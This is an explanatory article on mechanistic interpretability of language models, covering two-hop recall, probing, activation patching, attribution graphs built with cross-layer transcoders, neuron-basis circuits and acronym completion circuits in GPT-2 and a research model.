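# How completing names, acronyms, sequences and counts reveals intermediate computation in language models

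## What a completion task shows about the steps inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those numbers produce a particular answer. Much of its evidence comes from short sentences with one correct ending. Researchers give a model the beginning of a sentence, record what happens inside the model, and try to find the steps that lead to the word it writes.

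Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might compute something equivalent to it as an intermediate step, or it might have learned a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model does both in parallel. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

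### Why the missing word is useful

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) sets out questions of this type as a chain of facts. A starting entity e₀ leads through a relation r₀ to a second entity, which leads through another relation r₁ to the answer:

e₁ = r₀(e₀)
e₂ = r₁(e₁)

Here e₀ is Dallas, r₀ is "lies in the state of", e₁ is Texas, r₁ is "has as its capital" and e₂ is Austin. The middle entity, Texas, is called the bridge entity and does not appear in the text.

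The question determines the bridge entity, so researchers know what to look for before they examine the model. They can also replace Texas with another state inside the model and predict that the answer will change to that state's capital. Many crude disturbances can change a network's answer, but they are unlikely to produce that particular capital by accident. If the model relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should not change the answer. An open-ended request, such as one for a story, rarely allows such a precise test because many different steps could lead to an acceptable sentence.

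The bridge entity comes from how a person would break down the question, and a model may not break it down the same way. According to *Layer-Order Inversion*, it remains unclear whether models go through the individual facts or encode the combined relation, "capital of the state containing", as one unit. Failing to find Texas inside the model is therefore weaker evidence about its steps than a swap that changes the answer to Sacramento.

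### How a transformer produces the next token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the division can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is often a single token with a space before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

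For each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. In small models the list has hundreds of entries and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

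h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the contributions of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution and then run the rest of the network.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. Its QK part (query and key) decides where to look: it compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Its OV part (output and value) decides what to copy from the places that received weight. In symbols, the attention pattern is

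A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

where Q and K are projections of the residual stream, d is the size of the head, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Elhage and colleagues show that the two jobs come apart with a thought experiment on transformers that have attention but no MLPs. Run the model once and save its attention patterns, then run it again with the patterns frozen. In the second run the output is a simple linear function of the input tokens.

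The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the residual stream into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, attention heads route and combine information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. For the Dallas prompt, one would expect an MLP to turn the city into its state and a head to carry the result to the last word, though only an experiment can show whether that happens.

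After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Within each run, a layer can use only values that earlier layers have produced, and information moves between positions only from earlier to later ones.

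Some completions need no intermediate step. A token's embedding also reaches the logits directly, bypassing every layer, and Elhage and colleagues find that this direct path helps store common word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Completing a famous name can therefore reveal little about intermediate computation, so researchers who want to study it need to choose their tasks carefully.

### One prediction, several tokens, or a pattern

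The Dallas question tests a lookup within one prediction. The model receives the whole question and the next token determines the answer, so any use of Texas must happen during the single run that produces that token.

Other completions take several tokens. A model may write an acronym letter by letter, and a line of verse has many words before its rhyme. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next run, which makes it harder to say when the model arrived at the whole answer. For example, when the name "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", Elhage and colleagues observed attention heads that, at "R", attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". Such a head can finish the name correctly even if the model had not represented the full name before "R" appeared. Barez and colleagues write that most current methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components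 behind a behaviour, explain one particular token, and that computations over many tokens remain hard to summarise.

A prompt can also set a pattern for the model to continue. In the simplest case the pattern repeats, so after A B C A B the next item is C. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses a pattern with an unstated bridge entity. Its prompts list pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern", a city followed by the capital of its country, without mentioning the country or the rule. The study found that a very small set of attention heads identified the country. A wrong answer here is harder to diagnose than one on the Dallas question, because the model may have missed the rule, or found the rule but lacked the fact.

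### Evidence from answers and probes

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's answers. A correct answer shows that the model has some way of reaching it, but reveals little about how. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models frequently skip the intermediate entity. Some of the work it reviews traced failures to "shortcut neurons", which encode a direct link between the first and last entities in a chain. In arithmetic, models sometimes treat operations as if their order did not matter, which works for addition but not for subtraction.

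A model's mistakes can reveal more about its intermediate steps than its correct answers do. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, an attention head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because where the head attends is determined separately from what it copies. However, several mechanisms might produce the same mistake, and the model's answers alone are not enough to tell which one did.

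A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. A linear probe multiplies an activation by a learned matrix and adds a constant. If it can identify the state as Texas from the activations at "Dallas", that information is present in an accessible form. However, a powerful probe may compute the property itself from other clues, or fit noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on random labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones indicates how much the activations contribute.

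These safeguards don't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out the disconnect between the probe and the model it examines, and reviews experiments in which removing information that a probe decoded well did little harm to the model's performance on its original task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, using synthetic data, that networks encode properties incidentally, and that networks with less capacity were less likely to.

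A probe can predict a model's later output even when the model hasn't planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on its activations at "2" could correctly predict the "8" three numbers later, because the sequence is fixed and the probe has learned which number comes three places after a 2.

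The same paper reports a real case that looks similar. Dong and colleagues had argued in 2025 that a model's activations reveal attributes of text it has yet to write, and treated this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen rebuilt the experiment with the first sentences of 1,000 simple stories, asking models to add one sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could predict which of four common animals would appear from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the new sentence. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, reached 0.6 to 0.7 for Meta's Llama-3 8B and about 0.6 for two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models.

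They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token from one prompt to the other, at every layer. If those activations determined the animal, the second prompt should have produced the first prompt's animal. This happened in under 10% of cases, and the original animal usually stayed. The animal could still be represented across several earlier tokens, which the copying would have missed. But the result shows that a good probe score is not enough to conclude that the probed activations cause the model's answer.

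### Evidence from interventions

Copying activations in this way is an intervention, meaning that the experimenter changes something inside the running model and observes the output. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model then answers incorrectly, it needed that component for something, but it is less certain what for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" carries the information that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns one particular landmark. An ablation may damage any of this information.

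An answer that survives ablation is also ambiguous, because some networks have backup components that become active when the usual one fails. In one set of measurements cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually detectable, but it makes the ablated component look less important than it is.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different prompt. For the Colosseum, the procedure runs like this:

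1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for other components.

The usual measure M is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and the effect of patching a component is M before the patch minus M after it. The comparison doesn't measure what the two prompts share, so the Louvre patch will find components that deal with the landmark and miss those that only establish that the answer is a city. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. Extending the result to other prompts takes more experiments.

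The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original shows which ones are necessary to keep the answer, while copying from the original into an altered prompt shows which are sufficient to restore it. If an answer depends on activations A and B together, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. If either is enough alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one has no visible effect. The Dallas prompt partly resembles the second case because it has a two-step route alongside a shortcut, so an experiment that only broke activations could underestimate both routes.

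Steering strengthens, weakens or reverses a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form it adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

Researchers can obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, or they can use a feature, a direction or unit that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Swapping Texas for California was steering of this kind, since it pushed the Texas features down and the California features up. When the output changes as predicted, the direction has a causal influence on it, but the change doesn't show how that influence reaches the output. A California feature might make "Sacramento" more likely directly, without passing through anything that represents the request for a capital. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by checking how the features in between respond,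 as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed one group of features at a time.

Another worry is that an intervention may be too strong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15, which may put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Moderate patches can do the same. For example, if activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use and happens to give the answer the experimenter expected.

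Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four open models and ran 1.4 million interventions on them to test for false successes. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from its nearest normal neighbours did not expose these false successes, and on a task about "he" and "she" it did worse than chance. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, for a method that searches for an effective direction while barred from the ones that carry the genuine signal. These rates may be too low, because the check tests each neuron separately and would miss an abnormal combination of normal values. They still suggest that the risk of false success is greatest when an algorithm has searched for any intervention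 that gives the desired answer, and smaller when researchers specify both the replacement and the predicted word beforehand.

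## How attribution graphs are built and checked

Researchers need a guess about the steps inside the model before they can specify a swap and predict its result. The Dallas question suggests one, but many tasks don't, and even for Dallas researchers still have to find the activations that represent Texas. An attribution graph helps with both problems. It is a diagram that shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each pushed the others and the output up or down. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Dallas experiment on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*.

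### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs from learned features instead of the model's own neurons, because many neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. To get the features, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using many more features than there are neurons, with only a few active on any one token.

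Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

The encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ holds one direction for each feature. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The features then write to their own layer and to every later one, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over that layer and all earlier layers k:

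ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The decoder matrix W_dec^{k→ℓ} determines what the features at layer k write to layer ℓ. An ordinary per-layer transcoder has only the term with k = ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²
L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

L_MSE penalises the gap between the estimate and the MLP's true output y^ℓ. L_sparsity penalises active features, each weighted by the size of everything it writes. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh levels off, strengthening an already strong feature adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature adds more.

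The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

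Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, produce graphs with shorter paths than per-layer transcoders do. Many models amplify the same information layer after layer, which a per-layer transcoder represents as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show, and if the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

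### From replacement model to graph

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's estimates substituted for its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on varied text, using only tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the score. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

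The stand-in model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it can't explain the original's answers. The researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of each layer's rescaling step at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

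Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes (the constants added back) and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is a weight that adds up every direct route from source to target. These routes run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Written out, with ℓ_s and ℓ_t as the layers of the two features,

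w_{s→t} = Σ_{ℓ_s≤ℓ<ℓ_t} (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_{ℓ→ℓ_t} W_enc,t

J is the matrix that maps a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer to the resulting change at the target's. The weight excludes paths through other features, which appear in the graph as two or more consecutive edges.

A feature's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Here is a small graph for the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers. Its target feature promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 1.

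| Source node | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature for a request for a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Large-cities feature | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| **Pre-activation of the Austin feature** | | | **3.5** |

Since 3.5 is above the threshold, the Austin feature takes the value 3.5. If its weight to the "Austin" logit is 0.8, it adds 2.8 to that logit. The Dallas feature is the most active source but contributes only 0.5, because its weight is small. The table also includes both routes from the earlier experiment, one through Texas and one directly from Dallas.

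### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to one. If P is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

In the invented graph, the absolute values add up to 4.7, so the Texas feature supplies 2.0/4.7, or 43%, of the input to the Austin feature. If the Austin feature supplies 60% of the input to the "Austin" logit, the influence of Texas along this path is 0.43 × 0.60, or about 26%. B adds up such products over all paths. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly.

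By default, the pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The number of edges falls by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

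The last step is to group related features, because several often do the same job on a given prompt. For example, three features may respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for an acronym. The researchers combine such features into a supernode and treat it as one unit. They choose the groups by hand to suit the mechanism they want to describe, because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in published case studies show these supernodes as a few labelled boxes and leave out much of the pruned graph.

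### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test its predictions by changing features in the original model. They usually multiply the activations in a supernode by −1, which reverses the features rather than just removing them. In the invented graph, setting the Texas feature to zero lowers the Austin feature's input from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still above its threshold. Reversing the Texas feature lowers that input to −0.5 and switches the Austin feature off.

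Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they choose intervention strengths ad hoc. They often need negative values to change an answer, and suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. For example, some of the model's information about Texas may be in the error nodes, which the intervention does not change. Stronger interventions compensate for this, but carry the risk of false success described earlier.

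Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, changing it is complicated. Simply adding its contribution at each layer during a run can count the same effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already have altered layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers, for example 1 to 5.
2. Calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the chosen feature had its new value and everything else stayed the same.
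3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at those values.
4. Let the later layers run normally, except for the attention patterns, which stay frozen.

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes the answer. If researchers suppress A, B will fall almost automatically, because with attention frozen the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The fall is guaranteed when the patched range ends at B's own layer. Within the range, the fixed MLP outputs also partly or completely overwrite any further effects. The effects on C and the final answer are more informative, because the model's own later layers respond to the change and could produce results that contradict the graph.

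The researchers typically try several end layers for the range and report the one with the largest effect, so published effect sizes are closer to a maximum than an average. Picking a layer this way is less likely to determine the direction of the effect or the specific word that replaces the answer.

On 20 prompts, the researchers also ablated every feature in the graph and compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good support for using graphs to decide what to test. In a more demanding test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably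 from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain, unless a separate intervention has confirmed the chain's effect on the output.

### One graph for each token

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, so explaining a ten-token sentence takes ten graphs. The graph for the tenth token treats the first nine as given and doesn't explain why the model chose them.

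An attribution graph can include features from any earlier position, so researchers can look for plans by tracing backwards from a late token. For a rhyming couplet, they can build the graph for the last word and check whether its strongest paths lead back to the end of the first line. If a feature for that word was active there, before the model had written any of the second line, it is a candidate plan. A second graph, for a word in the middle of the second line, can show whether the same feature also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Both the plan and its influence remain hypotheses until researchers change the early feature and let the model write the line again.

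### Where the method falls short

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from that quarter, so they are poor evidence of how often a graph will reveal a clear mechanism for a new prompt.

Attribution graphs can fail because of error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. They say they found interesting mechanisms in other cases despite the errors, and that part of the problem is having too few features to cover everything the model knows.

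Another difficulty is that features become narrower as transcoders grow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features into supernodes solves this for a single prompt, but the features that belong in a supernode may differ on the next prompt.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also omits why heads attend to particular positions. It shows what information moved between positions, but on a multiple-choice question it can miss how the model picked the right option. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on cases in which attention patterns were not central, and they call a better treatment of attention one of the most important directions for future work. Their interventions can't reveal the omission because they hold the same patterns fixed. The graphs also leave out inactive features,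 even though a model may give an answer because something suppressed the alternative. Comparing a prompt on which the suppressed feature is active with one on which it isn't can recover some of these features.

A more basic problem is that the transcoder may imitate the MLPs' outputs without working in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the mechanisms match. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, argues that circuits of this kind may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose. It proposes training transformers in which most weights are zero, so that people can follow the circuits without a stand-in. This avoids the problem only for models trained that way. For existing models, Ameisen and colleagues hope that training the transcoder on broad data and matching every layer's output,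 rather than just the final answer, will keep its mechanisms close to the model's. They concede that neither guarantees this, and they use interventions to check.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes. In arithmetic, the team could check features against every two-digit sum, and they found numerous mistakes in their labels. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They still found imperfect labels good enough to reveal significant structure. But most topics have no complete list of cases to check against, so mistakes there are harder to find.

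### Open tools and ordinary neurons

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders could not repeat the Haiku experiments. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which combines tools for finding, displaying and verifying circuits. Anyone can also generate graphs on the website Neuronpedia, then change feature values and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia has since added a tool that also traces attention, for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

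Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from fully decomposing models towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the graphs need a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they built graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they measured the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Measuring each neuron's activation before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

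Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates the effect by gradually moving an activation from one value to another, which took ten backward passes through the network in their experiments. They instead used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron.

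The researchers tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where a model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. When they set only those 200 to their average values, the preference almost disappeared. They then repeated the Dallas experiment and found small sets of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the model's answers.

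Neuron graphs need no transcoder training and have no reconstruction errors, so they avoid two of the weaknesses above. They still have the problem with attention, since RelP also freezes attention patterns. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues had found that, when weak activations were ignored, transcoder features were substantially easier to interpret than neurons on automated measures. Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron result is consistent with that, because they measured how many neurons the model needs, not how easily a person can describe them.

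*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) addresses the second question by examining what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron whose inputs seem confusing may therefore have a simple role in the graph of a particular prompt. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, so a graph would still need to group them.

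In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its MLP units on each token. The model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than their others.

The result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may be readable even as a graph of all the ones that matter becomes harder to read in larger models. Graphs would still need pruning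 and grouping with either kind of unit.

### Describing graphs automatically

Grouping and labelling by hand limits how many graphs anyone can study. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to automate both steps, turning a set of prompts into a labelled graph. For each neuron, the system calculates an attribution profile, which records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. An algorithm then groups neurons whose profiles match on both counts. It therefore separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, because their effects would partly cancel out if they were steered together. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

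The profiles cover the whole prompt because nearby words are often not enough to explain a neuron's activity. Across Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained neuron activity well only in the first three layers.

To label a group, one language model reads the group's profile and proposes a description. A second model predicts the profile from the description alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. The team compared automatic and human labels for eight groups on questions like the Dallas one. For what activates a group, the automatic labels averaged 0.77 and the human ones 0.78. For what a group does to the output, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because the system generates several candidates and keeps the best one by this same score. The automatic label was clearly worse than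 the human one at predicting what activates the group that promotes "Austin", scoring 0.44 against 0.67. Because the profile comes from the same frozen approximation as the graph, even a high-scoring label needs an intervention to confirm that the group has that role in the model.

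## Acronyms: finding and assembling initial letters

To complete "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO", a model has to find the first letter of each word and write the letters in order. But models receive text as tokens, and a token such as "Digital" reaches the model as an entry in a vocabulary list, without its spelling. How much computation an acronym takes therefore depends on how the tokeniser divides the words and the answer. Researchers have traced acronym completion in two models whose tokenisers divide acronyms very differently.

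### One letter at a time in GPT-2

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small writes three-letter acronyms. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers built 800 prompts from unlikely combinations of nouns, such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CKL)", so that the model could not have memorised the answers. They used only acronyms that the tokeniser splits into three single letters. They also used only nouns whose first token is a space and a capital letter, as when "Cane" becomes " C" and "ane", and 381 of 6,775 common nouns qualified. GPT-2 did the task well. On average, the logit of the right letter was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter, which makes the right letter about nine times as likely.

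To find the components responsible, the researchers used activation patching. For each letter they altered the prompt in one of three ways and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. For the third letter, L, the prompts looked like this:

| What changed | Altered prompt | Effect of patching on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The word that supplies the letter | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | Large drop, up to about 5 logits |
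| The earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | Much smaller drop, spread over many heads |
| The letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | Larger drop than from changing the earlier words |

When the third word changed, patching in the early layers hurt performance only at the token " L". From layer 8 onwards, it hurt performance at "K" instead, the last letter written, where the model makes its next prediction. Components in those layers therefore moved the initial from one position to the other. Most of the effect came from four attention heads, which the researchers called letter mover heads: 8.11 (head 11 in layer 8), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. The MLPs did not matter, as the researchers had expected for a task that mostly moves information between positions.

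GPT-2 has separate tokens for a capital with a space before it and a capital without one, so a letter mover head has to turn " L" into "L". To check this in the weights, the researchers passed the embedding of each spaced capital through the OV part of the heads, which determines what a head copies, and looked at which tokens the result promoted. With all four heads added together, each spaced capital clearly promoted its unspaced version, but the pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone. This check used none of the 800 prompts, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose them.

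The letter movers also have to attend to the right word. For the second and third letters, they can use the letter just written to find it. After "CK", for example, the "K" helps direct them to the initial that follows Knee's. A weaker route supplies the same information from the words themselves. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend roughly to the previous token, carry the initial of "Knee" to " L", and then head 5.8 and two of the letter movers carry it to the last written letter. The four letter movers and these four other heads form a circuit of eight heads, about 5% of the model's total.

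The model predicts the first letter before any of the acronym has been written, so the heads must distinguish the first word from the third without using earlier letters. GPT-2 adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the text, to every token. But swapping the position embeddings of the first and third initials hardly changed the attention of head 8.11.

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also provides information about position. Because attention weights sum to one, a token near the start has few places to attend to and tends to give a larger share to the marker that opens the text. Later heads can use that share to estimate how early a token comes. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the shares that the first and third initials gave to the marker, in every head where this noticeably hurt performance. Head 8.11 then changed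 its attention far more than it had before. When they swapped the position embeddings as well, the model on average predicted the third word's initial as the first letter of the acronym. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect, perhaps because their shares are too similar, so the evidence is weaker for how the model finds the second word.

To test whether the eight heads were enough, the researchers replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset and restored the heads in the circuit one after another. With none restored, the model gave a wrong letter a higher logit than the correct one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the average logit difference for the third letter from −1 to about 2, and with all eight restored the model performed as well as the intact model or slightly better. However, the prompts all had the same layout, and averaging keeps whatever they have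 in common. The eight heads are enough to choose the letter, but the model may need others to detect that an acronym has begun.

### Three letters in one token

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Its tokeniser represents capitals as lower-case text after a marker that works like a Caps Lock key, so the model produced the answer as the single token "dag".

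In the attribution graph, a path starts at each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to each word feed features at the last position that promote tokens with that word's initial in the right place (D first, A second, G third). These feed a "say DAG" feature, which promotes the answer. There is also a "say DA_" feature group, where the underscore stands for any letter. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, also promote the answer.

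The researchers tested the graph by reversing the features for one word at a time. Each reversal suppressed the features for that word's initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed "say DA_". The effect on a word's own initial is weak evidence because it is nearly automatic in such experiments. The effect on "say DA_" is more useful because it supports the claim that these features depend on two words at once.

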